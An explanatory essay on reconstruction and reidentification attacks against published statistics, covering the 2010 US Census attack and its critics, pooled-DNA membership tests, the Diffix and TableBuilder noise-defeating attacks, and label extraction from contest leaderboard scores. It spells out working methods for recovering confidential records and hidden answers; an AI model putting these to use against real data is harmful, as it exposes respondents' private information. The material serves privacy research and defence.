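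The disagreements by age group come from swapping, which changed the original records before the Bureau made any tables, and from ambiguity in the tables, which left the solver to pick one of several solutions. Swapping explains nearly all the errors in the smallest blocks, which the Bureau had targeted for swaps. In those blocks the rebuilt file is almost a perfect copy of the swapped file, but only 74.0 percent of records match the original. In large blocks the swapped file is close to the original, and most of the errors come from the solver's choices.

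Exact ages are harder to recover because no block table divides the age groups above 21 into single years. The tract tables give single years, but they don't show which block a 37-year-old lives in. Leaving out the tract tables lowers agreement with the original records from 46.6 to 42.8 percent by exact age and from 91.9 to 89.7 percent by age group. Agreement by exact age is highest, at 62.9 percent, in blocks with 1,000 or more residents. These blocks often contain group quarters, where many residents are of similar age.

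The rebuilt file always has the same sexes and age groups as the swapped file because two tables list them directly. In a block where everyone gave the same race and ethnicity answers, the solver cannot get those wrong either. The overall agreement rate of 91.9 percent therefore shows that the tables contain the records, but not how much more an attacker learns than someone who guesses the most common answer.

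### What the attack left out

The rebuilt file is a copy of the swapped file, and the team did not try to undo the swaps, so even where only one solution exists, a rebuilt record may describe someone who lived in a different block. The table above suggests that this matters most in blocks with fewer than ten people, where about a quarter of the swapped records do not match the original.

The attack also covered only five characteristics and did not group people into households, so it reveals nothing about family relationships, which respondents may most want to keep private. The Bureau did publish tables on household relationships, and Abowd and colleagues outline how an attacker could add them to the reconstruction. They did not carry this out, so the experiment does not show how accurately the resulting file would reproduce real households.

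The team also weakened the attack by using fewer than a fifth of the published table sets and by not using statistical models to choose among solutions. An attacker who knew, for example, that siblings usually give the same race answers could probably improve on the solver's arbitrary choices.

### Many solutions, or nearly the same one

The Census Bureau began publishing results from earlier versions of the attack in 2019, in court cases about the 2020 census and in presentations to its scientific advisers. It also explained the attack in a public webinar. The Bureau had decided to use differential privacy based on reconstruction results alone, before the work on linking rebuilt records to names. One early estimate was that an attacker with accurate outside data could identify 179 million people, about 58 percent of the population.

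Krishnamurty Muralidhar, a business professor at the University of Oklahoma, disputed that figure in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022). He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each assigns different identities to the records. The Bureau had used just one. He considered its claims "highly suspect and easily refuted" unless it could show that the solution was unique, or that most solutions gave the same person the same identity.

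Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) developed the criticism in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*. They added that agencies could prevent reconstruction by using traditional methods properly, and that the size of the areas for which an agency releases exact counts matters even more than the method.

The number of solutions, however, is a poor measure of how much they differ. If 16 adults in a block are each the only person of their sex in a five-year age group, the block tables alone allow 5¹⁶ ways to assign their exact ages, or about 153 billion reconstructions. All of these could agree on everyone's sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Ambiguity about race multiplies in the same way. Fifty blocks like the altered one above, with two interchangeable children in each, have 2⁵⁰ joint solutions, more than a quadrillion, but each child has only two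 possible answers and the adults' records are the same in every solution.

The objection depends on the solutions being far apart, and solution variability measures that distance. In blocks where solution variability is zero, the objection fails for anyone using the 38 age groups. It also fails in part elsewhere, because an attacker links records to names by block, sex and age, and every solution has the same combinations of block, sex and age group. Judging by the shares that Abowd and colleagues give for each block size, about 23 percent of the population were the only people in their block with their sex and age group. Only the race and ethnicity in such a person's row can vary between solutions.

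Muralidhar had supported his case by reconstructing one census tract in Laramie County, Wyoming. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), a reply from the Bureau's side, he used the wrong version of the 2010 data categories and chose an unrepresentative block. The reply also argues that variability cannot undermine the measured rate of correct identifications, because the simulated attacker worked without the confidential answers and any errors from choosing the wrong solution had already lowered that rate.

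That argument answers the charge that the Bureau exaggerated the attacker's average success, but it does not give the attacker confidence in any particular record. About 220 million people lived in blocks where several solutions fit the published tables, and for those blocks the attacker would need another source to find out which records are right.

The uncertainty also affects people in their block's racial or ethnic minority more than the 20.1 percent limit suggests. Every solution contains the same race and ethnicity answers for a block, so solutions can differ only in which residents have which answers. When a resident with the block's most common answer receives a different one, someone with a less common answer must receive the common one in return. At least half of the records that vary must therefore belong to people with less common answers, for whom a correct reconstruction would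 reveal the most. The critics' case is thus stronger for larger, mixed blocks than for small ones.

On geography, the evidence supports Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer. The share of people in blocks with only one solution falls from 99.3 percent in the smallest blocks to about 1 percent in those with 500 or more residents, although the Bureau used the same tables and method for all blocks. But the Bureau published these tables for every inhabited block, and 4.5 million blocks had fewer than 50 residents.

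Later in 2023, after former Bureau employee Simson Garfinkel had defended the change of method, Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer replied that they stood by their arguments. Their warning against confusing reconstruction with reidentification applies more to the early debate than to the final paper, in which Abowd and colleagues measure the two separately.

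## Do the rebuilt records reveal more than a good guess?

The rebuilt records contain no names, so an attacker has to work out whom they describe. In the second stage of the experiment, Abowd and colleagues matched the records to files that identify people, then counted how often an attacker would get the right race and ethnicity for the right person.

### Attaching names to the records

The attacker's named file gives each person's block, sex and age, but not their race or ethnicity. Within each block, a program looks for a rebuilt record with the same sex and age as someone in the named file. It tries exact age first and then age group, and uses each record only once, as in the comparison with the confidential files. When it finds a pair, it copies the rebuilt record's race and ethnicity to the named person. The pair is called a putative match because the attacker has not yet checked whether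 it is correct.

The team could check, because it had the original responses. It confirmed a match if the census had recorded the same person in that block with the same sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Instead of names, the team compared a code that the Bureau's linkage software assigns to each person from details such as name and address. Precision is the share of putative matches that are right:

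precision = confirmed matches / putative matches

Precision ignores everyone for whom the program finds no record, so an attack can be very precise and still miss many people.

The team used two named files. The first came from commercial databases that the Bureau had bought around the time of the 2010 census, and it had 286.7 million usable records. An outsider could have bought similar data, but only 37.1 percent of the records agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age group. The team extracted the second, ideal file from the census itself. It held the code, block, sex and age of 276 million people, 89 percent of the count, and left out those whose forms had too little information for the software to assign a code. The ideal file represents an attacker who knows exactly who lives where and how old they are. No outsider knew that for the whole country in 2010, though a neighbor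 or landlord may know it for one block. Abowd and colleagues report that commercial data from around 2020 are much more accurate.

### A guess does about as well on average

The table compares five sources from which an attacker could take a person's race and ethnicity. Two are guesses. One assigns everyone the most common answer in their block, and the other picks an answer at random in proportion to the block's published counts.

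| Source of race and ethnicity | Commercial data: correct (millions) | Commercial data: precision (%) | Ideal file: correct (millions) | Ideal file: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 82.8 | 49.4 | 237.5 | 86.1 |
| Swapped file | 80.5 | 48.5 | 228.4 | 85.3 |
| Rebuilt file | 68.5 | 41.2 | 208.5 | 77.9 |
| Most common answer in block | 76.3 | 45.9 | 205.1 | 76.6 |
| Proportional guess | 66.3 | 39.9 | 177.7 | 66.3 |

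With commercial data, guessing the most common answer was right for 7.8 million more people than using the rebuilt file. With the ideal file, the rebuilt records did 1.3 percentage points better than guessing. The headline figure of 208.5 million correct matches is therefore only slightly higher than an attacker could reach without rebuilding anyone's race.

Even the original responses reach only 49.4 percent with commercial data, mostly because the commercial file often lists people in the wrong block. With the ideal file they still reach only 86.1 percent, because neighbors can share a sex and age. If a White woman and an Asian woman, both 34, live in the same block, the program has to pair them with the two records arbitrarily.

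The guess does well because people on the same block tend to have the same answers. It is right about everyone who has the block's most common answer. The rebuilt file gets some of these people wrong, either because the solver picked the wrong solution or because the program swapped neighbors when pairing records.

### The critics' tests

Critics had pointed to this problem before the Bureau published such a table. In a 2021 court filing, the Bureau reported that 46.48 percent of its rebuilt records matched a real resident on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the Bureau had not calculated how many matches would occur by chance.

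Researchers generated 10,000 artificial blocks with realistic sizes and filled them with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. They then drew 10,000 new combinations of age and sex at random and checked every block for each one. On average, a combination appeared in 52.6 percent of the blocks. The average person lived in a block of about 250 people, and blocks of that size contained a random combination 75.8 percent of the time. For race and ethnicity, the researchers gave everyone the most common answer in the block, which is right for 77.8 percent of people. Multiplying 52.6 percent by 77.8 percent gives 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's figure.

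This simulation overstates how well random guessing does. It counts a hit whenever someone in the block has the random combination, even if that resident has already matched another random record. Abowd and colleagues use each resident only once and consider the higher rates spurious. Suppose a block has 250 residents, each equally likely to have any of 200 combinations of sex and year of age. A random combination is present about 71 percent of the time. But if an attacker draws 250 random records and each resident can match only one, about 52 percent of the records match.

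Ruggles and Van Riper have a stronger case about exact ages. The block tables mostly give adults' ages in five-year groups, and a random pick within a group is right about a fifth of the time. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) report in *Escalation of Commitment* that Muralidhar's 2022 paper also found the rebuilt exact ages little better than random ones.

With ages grouped, the rebuilt file agrees with the swapped file on 95.2 percent of records. An attacker who copied the sexes and age groups from the tables and gave everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would agree on about 78 percent. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the random draws got age and sex right in 2.6 percent of cases, while the Bureau's early attack got age, sex, race and ethnicity all right in just over 20 percent.

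Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, used a person's street address to find their block, then guessed the block's most common race and ethnicity. He took the counts from a version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had processed with its new noise-based method, and treated the ordinary 2010 tables as the truth. The guesses had an average precision of 75 percent and covered 98 percent of adults. By the Bureau's 2021 figures, its own attack with ideal data reached the same precision for 85 percent of people, and it also needed their age and sex. In the final version, the attack covers 97 percent of people with a precision of 77.9 percent. Francis's guess was practically certain for 11 percent of adults, because everyone in their block gave the same race and ethnicity.

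Francis argues from this that if inferring someone's race from their block violates privacy, the new method doesn't prevent the violation. If such an inference doesn't violate privacy, the Bureau measured the wrong thing when it counted correct inferences about race as harm done by the old tables. He takes the second view, citing the Bureau's own handbook, which describes guessing that a Montana resident is White as a legitimate use of statistics. He limits his conclusion to the evidence at the time: "The threat may exist, but has not been demonstrated."

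His test shows that average precision can't be used to distinguish a leak from a legitimate inference, because it is the same for tables with and without the new noise. But the test can't detect a leak that affects only people who differ from their neighbors. Guessing the most common answer gives the wrong result for every one of them, whatever the tables contain.

### Leaving one person out

Abowd and colleagues accept that the guesses match their attack nationally, but argue that the average is the wrong measure. Some inferences about a person would be just as good if that person had never answered the census. In 2020, 96.7 percent of the 20,463 residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as White alone. An attacker who knows that Jane Doe lives there can be 96.7 percent confident that she is White, and could be just as confident if she had not returned her form. Abowd and colleagues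 do not count this as a breach of confidentiality. They count only the accuracy that an attacker gains from the target's own record, so their baseline for each person is what an attacker could infer from tables made without that record, which they call a leave-one-out inference.

In their example, a block has ten residents, nine White and one Asian, none of them Hispanic. If the target is one of the White residents, the tables without that person show eight White residents and one Asian. An attacker who guesses the most common answer chooses White, and one who guesses in proportion to the counts chooses White with probability 8/9. If the target is the Asian resident, the other nine are all White, and both attackers are certain to be wrong. Over the whole block, the most common answer is right nine times out of ten. The proportional guess is right 9 × 8/9 = 8 times on average, or 80 percent.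 (The paper gives 81.1 percent, but its own rule gives 80.)

Now suppose that the Asian resident is the only man aged 40 to 44 in the block. The rebuilt file contains one Asian man in that age group, and anyone who knows the man's address and age can tell that the record is his. If the Bureau had left him out of the tables, there would be no such record. Including his answers therefore takes the attacker from certainly wrong about his race to certainly right. Over the whole block, the rebuilt file is right ten times and the guess nine times, so average accuracy changes little even though one person has completely lost his confidentiality.

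A full comparison would have required the team to delete each of the 308.7 million records in turn and repeat the swapping, the tables and the reconstruction every time. Instead, it calculated the two guesses from the published counts, which include the target's own answer. This shortcut slightly favors the guesses. In the ten-person block, it gives the proportional guess a one-in-ten chance of being right about the Asian resident, instead of none, and raises its overall accuracy to 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent.

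### People unlike their neighbors

The team then looked at the people for whom the difference should be greatest. They met three conditions:

- Their race and ethnicity differed from the most common answer in their block.
- Nobody else in the block had their sex and age group.
- Only one set of records fit the block's tables, so the solver had no choices to make.

| | Commercial data | Ideal file |
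|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 908,000 | 3,364,000 |
| Matched to a rebuilt record | 587,000 | 2,418,000 |
| Race and ethnicity correct | 560,000 | 2,301,000 |
| Precision, rebuilt file (%) | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Precision, most common answer (%) | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Precision, proportional guess (%) | 20.9 | 20.2 |

For people who don't have the most common answer, the rebuilt file is right about 95 percent of the time. Guessing the most common answer is right 3 percent of the time, but this comparison isn't very informative because that guess is bound to do badly for this group. The proportional guess, which is right 21 percent of the time, is a fairer comparison because it sometimes picks a less common answer. The gap between 21 and 95 percent is the best evidence in the experiment that the 2010 tables revealed individual responses.

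The 95 percent accuracy applies only to people whom the program matched to a record, although the paper's abstract gives it for the whole group of 3.4 million. With the ideal file, the attack correctly inferred the answers of 2.3 million people, about 68 percent of the group and 0.7 percent of the population. For another 946,000, the rebuilt file had no record of the right sex and age group in their block. The original responses matched everyone in the group, so swapping protected these people.

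The commercial column is also limited to people whom the commercial file placed in the same block as the census did, and most of the file's records did not meet that condition. An attacker could not tell in advance which records did, so someone who used the whole file would have been wrong more than 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent figure is realistic for an attacker who already knows that the target lives at the address, such as a neighbor or a school.

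The team also used the original responses to decide who belonged to the group. An attacker would have to select people whose rebuilt records look unusual for the block, and some of those records belong to households that the Bureau had swapped in from elsewhere. Precision for people selected this way could be higher or lower. Abowd and colleagues say that an attacker can reidentify the Montana resident who reported four races with 95.2 percent precision, but that is the average for the whole group, and the Bureau was more likely to swap households whose members had a race that was unique in the block.

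The advantage over guessing extends beyond this group. In blocks with fewer than 100 residents, 23.8 million people had a race and ethnicity that differed from the most common one in their block, more than a third of all such people in the country. In every size class of these blocks, the rebuilt records were right for more than half of the matches and beat the proportional guess by at least 32.6 percentage points. The advantage shrinks as block size increases, and in the largest blocks the rebuilt file is little better than the proportional guess.

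### Do the matches identify anyone?

Muralidhar and Ruggles argue that most of the Bureau's matches do not identify anybody. In their example, ten non-Hispanic White women aged 22 to 24 live in the same block. The program pairs their ten names with ten identical records in an arbitrary order, and the Bureau then confirms all ten matches, though nobody has singled out any of the women. A report by the Bureau's research group had described reidentification studies as a search for unique combinations of characteristics. By Muralidhar and Ruggles's count, only 17.4 percent of the population are the only people in their block with their sex and age group, so most of the Bureau's putative matches, which cover 97 percent of the ideal file, must be random.

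They also call the confirmation step circular. The code that identifies a person comes from the attacker's named file, and the rebuilt records have no such code. An attacker who rebuilt nothing and just listed a block's residents would find that every code on the list matched the census. Ruggles made the same point in a separate 2024 paper.

The critics are right about the national totals. For the ten women, a confirmed match shows only that the attacker put the right race next to each name, which the block's published totals alone would have allowed. But a confirmed match also requires the correct race and ethnicity, and those come from the rebuilt file. Where neighbors differ in race or ethnicity, a match can fail, and the proportional guess fails about four times out of five in the group above. Everyone in that group also meets the critics' condition, because nobody else in the block shares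 their sex and age group. If 17.4 percent of the population meet that condition, that is about 54 million people, though a guess would be right about most of them.

They also argue that an attacker can only rebuild the swapped file, so "the vulnerable individuals are still protected". But swapping failed to protect most people unlike their neighbors. The swapped file still contained a matching record for 72 percent of them, and more than 95 percent of those records gave the correct race and ethnicity.

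The rest of the paper makes reconstruction look easier than the Bureau had claimed. Muralidhar and Ruggles take a block in Manhattan with 50 women aged 22 to 24 and work out everyone's race and ethnicity by subtracting a few published tables from each other. There are 43 non-Hispanic White women, one Hispanic White woman, five non-Hispanic Asian women and one Hispanic woman of some other race. They say the same arithmetic can reconstruct everyone in 88 percent of inhabited blocks. Abowd and colleagues found only one solution in 70 percent, apparently because they don't treat "two or more races" as a single answer, as the critics do. Muralidhar and Ruggles infer that the Bureau must have known about this in 2010 and cannot blame advances in technology for having to change its methods.

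This is a fair challenge to the Bureau's account of its decision, but it doesn't make the tables safer, because more people can carry out an attack that needs only subtraction than one that needs a commercial solver. The challenge also limits what Ruggles and Van Riper can claim when they write that the method performs "little better than a roll of the dice". They make the same observation about the tables, and note that the exact year of age is missing. Their comparison with chance applies to exact age, but not to age groups, which subtraction can recover.

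Muralidhar and Ruggles are more persuasive about household relationships, which respondents are more likely to consider sensitive. The Bureau published no block table that crosses relationship with age, sex and race together, so Muralidhar and Ruggles expect many different reconstructions to fit. Abowd and colleagues expect that adding the relationship tables would instead widen the gap between reconstruction and guessing, but neither side offers results.

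### Better guesses

The choice of baseline can affect the size of the gap. An attacker with a named file has surnames, which carry information about race and ethnicity. Kenny and colleagues (2021) predicted individuals' race from their names and census data, and the Bureau's new noise did not make the predictions worse. In a 2023 reply, Jarmin and colleagues objected that the analysis did not distinguish general inferences from those that depend on a person's own response, the distinction that the leave-one-out argument relies on.

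Abowd and colleagues left names out of both the attack and the guesses, and they call the resulting gap between the two a lower bound on the loss of confidentiality. That may not be true for the group with 95 percent precision. Adding surnames would make the guesses better, perhaps much better for Hispanic and Asian residents, while the rebuilt file's precision could rise by at most 5 points. The gap would shrink but probably not close, because a surname rarely shows which of several races a person reported.

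Family members raise a similar problem. Suppose a couple and their child are the only Asian residents of a block. If the child's record is removed, the parents' records remain, and an attacker who knows that the three live together can still guess the child's race. Leave-one-out reasoning permits this inference because it doesn't depend on the child's own answers, though the family might disagree. The criterion is narrower than the everyday idea of privacy, and Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that it permits some harmful inferences, which they regard as a matter for policy.

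In 2023, Dick and colleagues published a reconstruction of census data in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that used gradient descent instead of the Bureau's solver. Gradient descent adjusts an artificial dataset step by step until its totals come close to the published ones. As Abowd and colleagues describe it, the attack was very successful at finding people with unique characteristics, and it scored each rebuilt record by how likely it was to be right. The Bureau's method gives certainty where only one solution fits, but no comparable measure of confidence elsewhere. An attacker could use the scores to start with the most reliable records, even in large, mixed blocks. Dick and colleagues did not match their records to named people in a decennial census, so their work supports the Bureau's claims about reconstruction but not its reidentification rates.

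### No documented attack

Muralidhar and Ruggles say that nobody has documented a case of reidentification from published decennial tables. Ruggles and Van Riper argued earlier that nobody would bother, because the census asks only a few basic questions and voter or property records often contain the answers.

This affects how likely an attack is, and so how much accuracy is worth giving up to prevent one. The 2010 tables had been public for more than a decade by 2024, and if they had been an easy source of valuable confidential information, some misuse might have come to light. The argument is weaker for children, whose race and ethnicity are often missing from commercial databases, and for people whose race those databases record wrongly.

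But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the tables prevent reidentification. Someone who uses them to add race to a private mailing list leaves no trace in the Bureau's systems and has no reason to publish the method. Abowd and colleagues point out that redistricting consultants and local demographers keep files of names and addresses and routinely convert census tables into records to improve those files. Their purposes are legitimate and nobody would report their work as an attack, but it involves the same matching step. Title 13 also forbids publishing identifiable data even if nobody has used it to identify anyone.

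Unlike the Bureau's team, an outside attacker does not have the original responses. The attacker can be sure that a rebuilt record is in the swapped file but cannot check whether it is true of the person in question, as Ruggles and Van Riper pointed out in 2021. However, a small survey could provide an estimate of the error rate, and the Bureau has published such rates in its 2021 court filing and in the later paper.

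## Attacks on other published statistics and scores

The Census Bureau chose which tables to publish, and an attacker had to work with those. In other systems the attacker chooses the questions, as in the proofs about sums over random subsets. Researchers have attacked both kinds of release, and several publishers changed their practices as a result.

### Pooled DNA: detecting membership

Until 2008, researchers who compared the DNA of patients with that of healthy people often posted summary data for each group. The data gave the share of the group's DNA that carried a particular variant at each of hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer et al., 2008) showed that anyone with a person's DNA profile can use these shares to tell whether that person was in the group.

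At each position, let y be the person's own share (0, ½ or 1, because everyone has two copies), p the share in a reference population and m the share in the pool. The test computes

|y − p| − |y − m|

which is positive if the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. One position shows almost nothing. In a pool of 1,000 people, chance differences between the pool and the population are dozens of times larger than the shift that one member causes. But over s independent positions the shifts add up in proportion to s, while the chance differences grow only as √s. A member of a pool of N people therefore stands out by roughly √(s/N) standard deviations, or about ten if there are 100,000 positions and 1,000 people.

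Homer and colleagues could detect a person who had contributed less than 0.1 percent of the DNA in a mixture. They had forensic uses in mind, but in 2008 the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, took summary data from genetic studies off their open websites and made researchers apply for access. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health reopened the summary data of most studies, except those the institutions involved consider sensitive.

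This attack reveals whether a person is in the pool, but it does not rebuild their record. The attacker already has the person's DNA profile, but learning that the person is in the pool can still do harm. If everyone in the pool has schizophrenia, for example, the attacker learns the person's diagnosis. Adding enough noise to the statistics to prevent someone from rebuilding the records may not hide who is in the pool.

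### Survival curves and averages

Medical trials often publish a Kaplan–Meier curve, which shows the estimated share of patients still alive at each point in time. Each death multiplies the height of the curve by 1 − 1/r, where r is the number of patients still under observation. Suppose one of 100 patients dies, so the curve drops to 0.99. Some patients then leave the study alive, which does not move the curve, and the next death lowers it to 0.9702. The ratio of the two heights is 0.98, so 50 patients were under observation at the second death, and 49 must have left between the two deaths.

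Guyot and colleagues (2012), in *Enhanced Secondary Analysis of Survival Data*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. A researcher reads the coordinates off the printed curve with digitizing software and adds any published counts of patients at risk and of deaths. The algorithm assumes that patients leave the study at an even rate between the published counts. It outputs one row per patient, with a time and whether the patient died or left. In their tests, this data reproduced survival rates and median survival times very accurately. It reproduced hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two treatments, reasonably well only if the original paper had reported the numbers at risk or the total number of deaths.

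Medical journals still publish these curves, and statisticians use the algorithm to combine trials whose original data they cannot get. The rebuilt rows contain no age, sex or other characteristic that would help link them to a name, so this kind of reconstruction has caused less concern than the census case.

Averages of whole numbers also reveal information about the underlying data, because an average of n whole numbers must be a whole number divided by n. If 25 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, the mean must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported mean of 3.47 cannot be right. Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced this check in *The GRIM Test*. They looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply it to 71, of which 36 contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine datasets. All nine confirmed an error, and three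 of the articles needed extensive corrections.

The arithmetic that can show a mean is wrong can also recover the exact total from a correct one. If 25 people's whole-number scores have a mean of 3.48, the total must be 87. With fewer than 100 people, a mean rounded to two decimal places is always enough to work out the total.

SPRITE, a method that Heathers and colleagues described in 2018, searches for complete sets of answers that fit a published mean, standard deviation and sample size. It starts from a set with the right mean, then repeatedly moves one answer up and another down until the standard deviation fits. If five people answer on a scale from 1 to 7 with a mean of 2.20 and a standard deviation of 2.68, the only possible answers are four 1s and a 7. With a mean of 4.00 and a standard deviation of 1.87, four sets fit: 2, 3, 4, 4, 7; 1, 4, 4, 5, 6; 2, 3, 3, 6, 6; and 2, 2, 5, 5,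 6. Heathers and colleagues meant SPRITE for finding implausible results. It does not show who gave which answer, but in the first example, a colleague who knows that one of the five disliked the product could work out whether that person answered 1 or 7.

### Diffix: unlimited questions with a little noise

Aircloak's commercial product Diffix let analysts ask unlimited counting questions about a confidential database. It added bell-curve noise to each count, with one layer of standard deviation 1 for every condition in the question. It also suppressed small counts and banned many operations, including "or". Aircloak reported that the French data protection authority had found that Diffix met the European legal standard for anonymity.

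From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim (2018) describe their entry in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*. Their target was a table of 827 loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and wanted to find out which loans had status C.

The theory requires counts over random subsets. Listing the members of each subset would have taken many conditions, and Diffix would have added a layer of noise for each condition. Cohen and Nissim instead used arithmetic on the client number to select a subset with no visible pattern in a single condition. One query multiplied the client number by 2, raised the result to the power 0.7 and selected the client if a certain digit was divisible by 5. They combined 25 prime multipliers, 14 exponents, five digit positions and two divisors to make 3,500 such queries.

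Diffix added errors with a standard deviation of 4 to these counts. Cohen and Nissim then ran Dwork, McSherry and Talwar's linear program on the answers. It correctly identified the status of all 73 loans with client numbers between 2000 and 3000, and of every loan in three other ranges, which contained 110, 130 and 142 loans. The square root of 142 is about 12, so the noise was well below the level at which it would, in theory, begin to protect the records. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, accuracy passed 95 percent at 1,150 queries and 99 percent at 2,050.

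An attacker has to know the client numbers first, but the same method can find them. In another simulation, 12 of 100 possible numbers were in use, and the method identified 11 of the 12 with no false alarms. This tests membership for all 100 numbers at once, and membership detection and reconstruction are the same calculation here, unlike in the DNA case.

Aircloak announced that two teams had succeeded and that it had fixed both problems. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018), which presents another attack on the product, reports that Aircloak blocked Cohen and Nissim's method by restricting the functions analysts could use in queries. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version that no longer lets analysts specify which people an answer may include.

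### TableBuilder: noise that averages out

The Australian Bureau of Statistics already had such a restriction in TableBuilder, an online tool for making tables from its census. Users can select people only by census categories such as age or suburb. The tool changes each count by a random amount of at most a few people and shows very small counts as zero. Repeating a query does not help an attacker, because the tool always adds the same noise to a count of the same group.

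Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, showed how to ask different questions that have the same true answer. Suppose a user wants the exact population of a town. The user divides the age groups into two sets and asks for the number of residents in each. The two true counts add up to the town's population. Any other division gives the same true total, but its sets contain different people, so their counts get new noise. Twelve age groups can be divided into two sets in 2,047 ways.

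If every count is off by at most 2, the average of 200 such sums has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and rounding it to the nearest whole number almost always gives the true population. To find the number of residents aged 90, the attacker calculates this rounded average once for a set of other ages and once for that set with 90 added. The difference between the two results is the exact count, even if TableBuilder shows a zero.

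Asghar and Kaafar tried the attack on a software interface that used the tool's algorithm with noise of up to 2. They used artificial data and a characteristic with 107 possible values. With 50 divisions per value, the attack found 104 of the 107 counts exactly. With 200 divisions, it found all of them, including six that the interface had suppressed. They also tested the attack on an extract from 1994 US census data, with noise of up to 5. With 250 divisions, it recovered 93.4 percent of 111 counts by year of age.

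For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar did not try the attack on the real Australian census. The Australian Bureau of Statistics acknowledged that the attack applied to TableBuilder and said that it would cap the number of queries per user, give unregistered guests only highly aggregated data and monitor the usage logs. Asghar and Kaafar welcomed the tighter access but doubted that caps would be enough, since 100 queries remove noise of at most 2 from most counts. They also argued that nobody can reliably distinguish malicious queries from ordinary ones, and concluded that the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of queries.

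Their attack recovers exact tables rather than records, so it leaves the user where readers of the 2010 US census tables started.

### Contests: finding one answer at a time

In a machine-learning contest, the organizer publishes test questions, such as medical images to classify, and keeps the answers secret. Participants upload lists of guesses, and a server returns a score for each list. The secret answers correspond to the confidential records, and each uploaded list is a query the participant writes.

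Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, define the score as the average of a penalty over all n questions. In the simplest case the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the score is the share of wrong answers:

error(u) = (number of questions i where uᵢ ≠ yᵢ) / n

where u is the list of guesses and y the list of correct answers. If a participant uploads two lists that differ only on question i, every other term cancels and only the penalty for that question can change the score. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a drop from 0.412 to 0.411 means that the new answer to question i is right, and a rise to 0.413 means that the old one was. If there are more than two options, the score may also stay the same, which rules out both answers.

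A participant who repeats this can find n answers with about n submissions, and better designs need fewer. The score for answering "no" to every question shows how many questions have "yes" as the correct answer. The score of any later submission then gives the number of correct "yes" answers among the questions the participant marked "yes", which is an exact sum over a subset the participant chose. With Lindström's design for weighing coins, 256 submissions would be enough for 1,024 yes-or-no questions.

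Organizers have long known about such risks. Kaggle, a contest platform founded in 2010, mainly limited how often participants could submit, according to Blum and Hardt, and also rounded scores to five decimal places. Scores rounded that finely would still show a change in one answer among tens of thousands. Kaggle also splits the test questions into a public and a private portion. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) explains that participants see a running score on the public portion, while the organizer uses the private portion for the final ranking and reveals those scores only at the end. Answers recovered from the public portion therefore don't help anyone win.

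### Several answers from one score

Many contests ask participants for probabilities and score them by log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the participant gave to the correct answer. An error rate reveals only how many answers were wrong, but with log-loss a participant can choose probabilities so that every possible answer adds a different amount to the score.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two questions and three options each. The participant gives option A a probability of e⁻² on question 1 and e⁻⁸ on question 2, and option B e⁻¹ and e⁻⁴. Option C gets the rest. Each possible correct answer then adds a known amount to the total:

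| | A is correct | B is correct | C is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Question 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.02 |

If the server reports an average of 3, the total is 6. The only way to get 6 is 2 + 4, so the answers are A and B.

Whitehill used this method in a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening in May and June 2017. The contest had 512 test images in three categories and allowed five submissions a day. With each submission, he found the answers for up to six images. He gave every other image either its known answer or equal probabilities, so that it added a known amount to the score. Six images in three categories have 729 possible sets of answers. With seven images, he could not find probabilities that kept all the possible scores far enough apart to distinguish after rounding.

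After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 answers, a perfect log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 participants, without training a model. By design, this stage didn't affect the final ranking, which Kaggle based on a larger test set. He dropped to 225th on that set. He also showed in simulations that the method still works if the server scores only a fixed, unknown part of the test questions. He recommended judging participants only on questions for which the server has never reported a score.

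Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, replaced Whitehill's search for suitable probabilities with prime numbers. For five yes-or-no questions, the participant assigns the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and gives "yes" a probability of p/(1 + p) on each question, which is 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. Suppose that the correct answers are no, yes, yes, no, yes. The probabilities given to the correct answers multiply to

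1/3 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 1/8 × 11/12 = 165/6,912

The participant can calculate this product from the score as e^(−5 × log-loss). The denominator is 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 whatever the answers are, so the participant can also work out the numerator, which is 165. The only way to factor 165 into primes is 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth answers must be "yes" and the other two "no".

In principle, one score can reveal the answers to any number of questions, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In simulations with ordinary arithmetic, a single score always revealed every answer for up to ten questions. With one submission for every five questions, the attack recovered every answer in four real datasets, the largest with 25,000 film reviews. The attack on the reviews took 5,000 submissions but only 53 milliseconds of computation. With a limit of five submissions a day, it would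 have taken almost three years.

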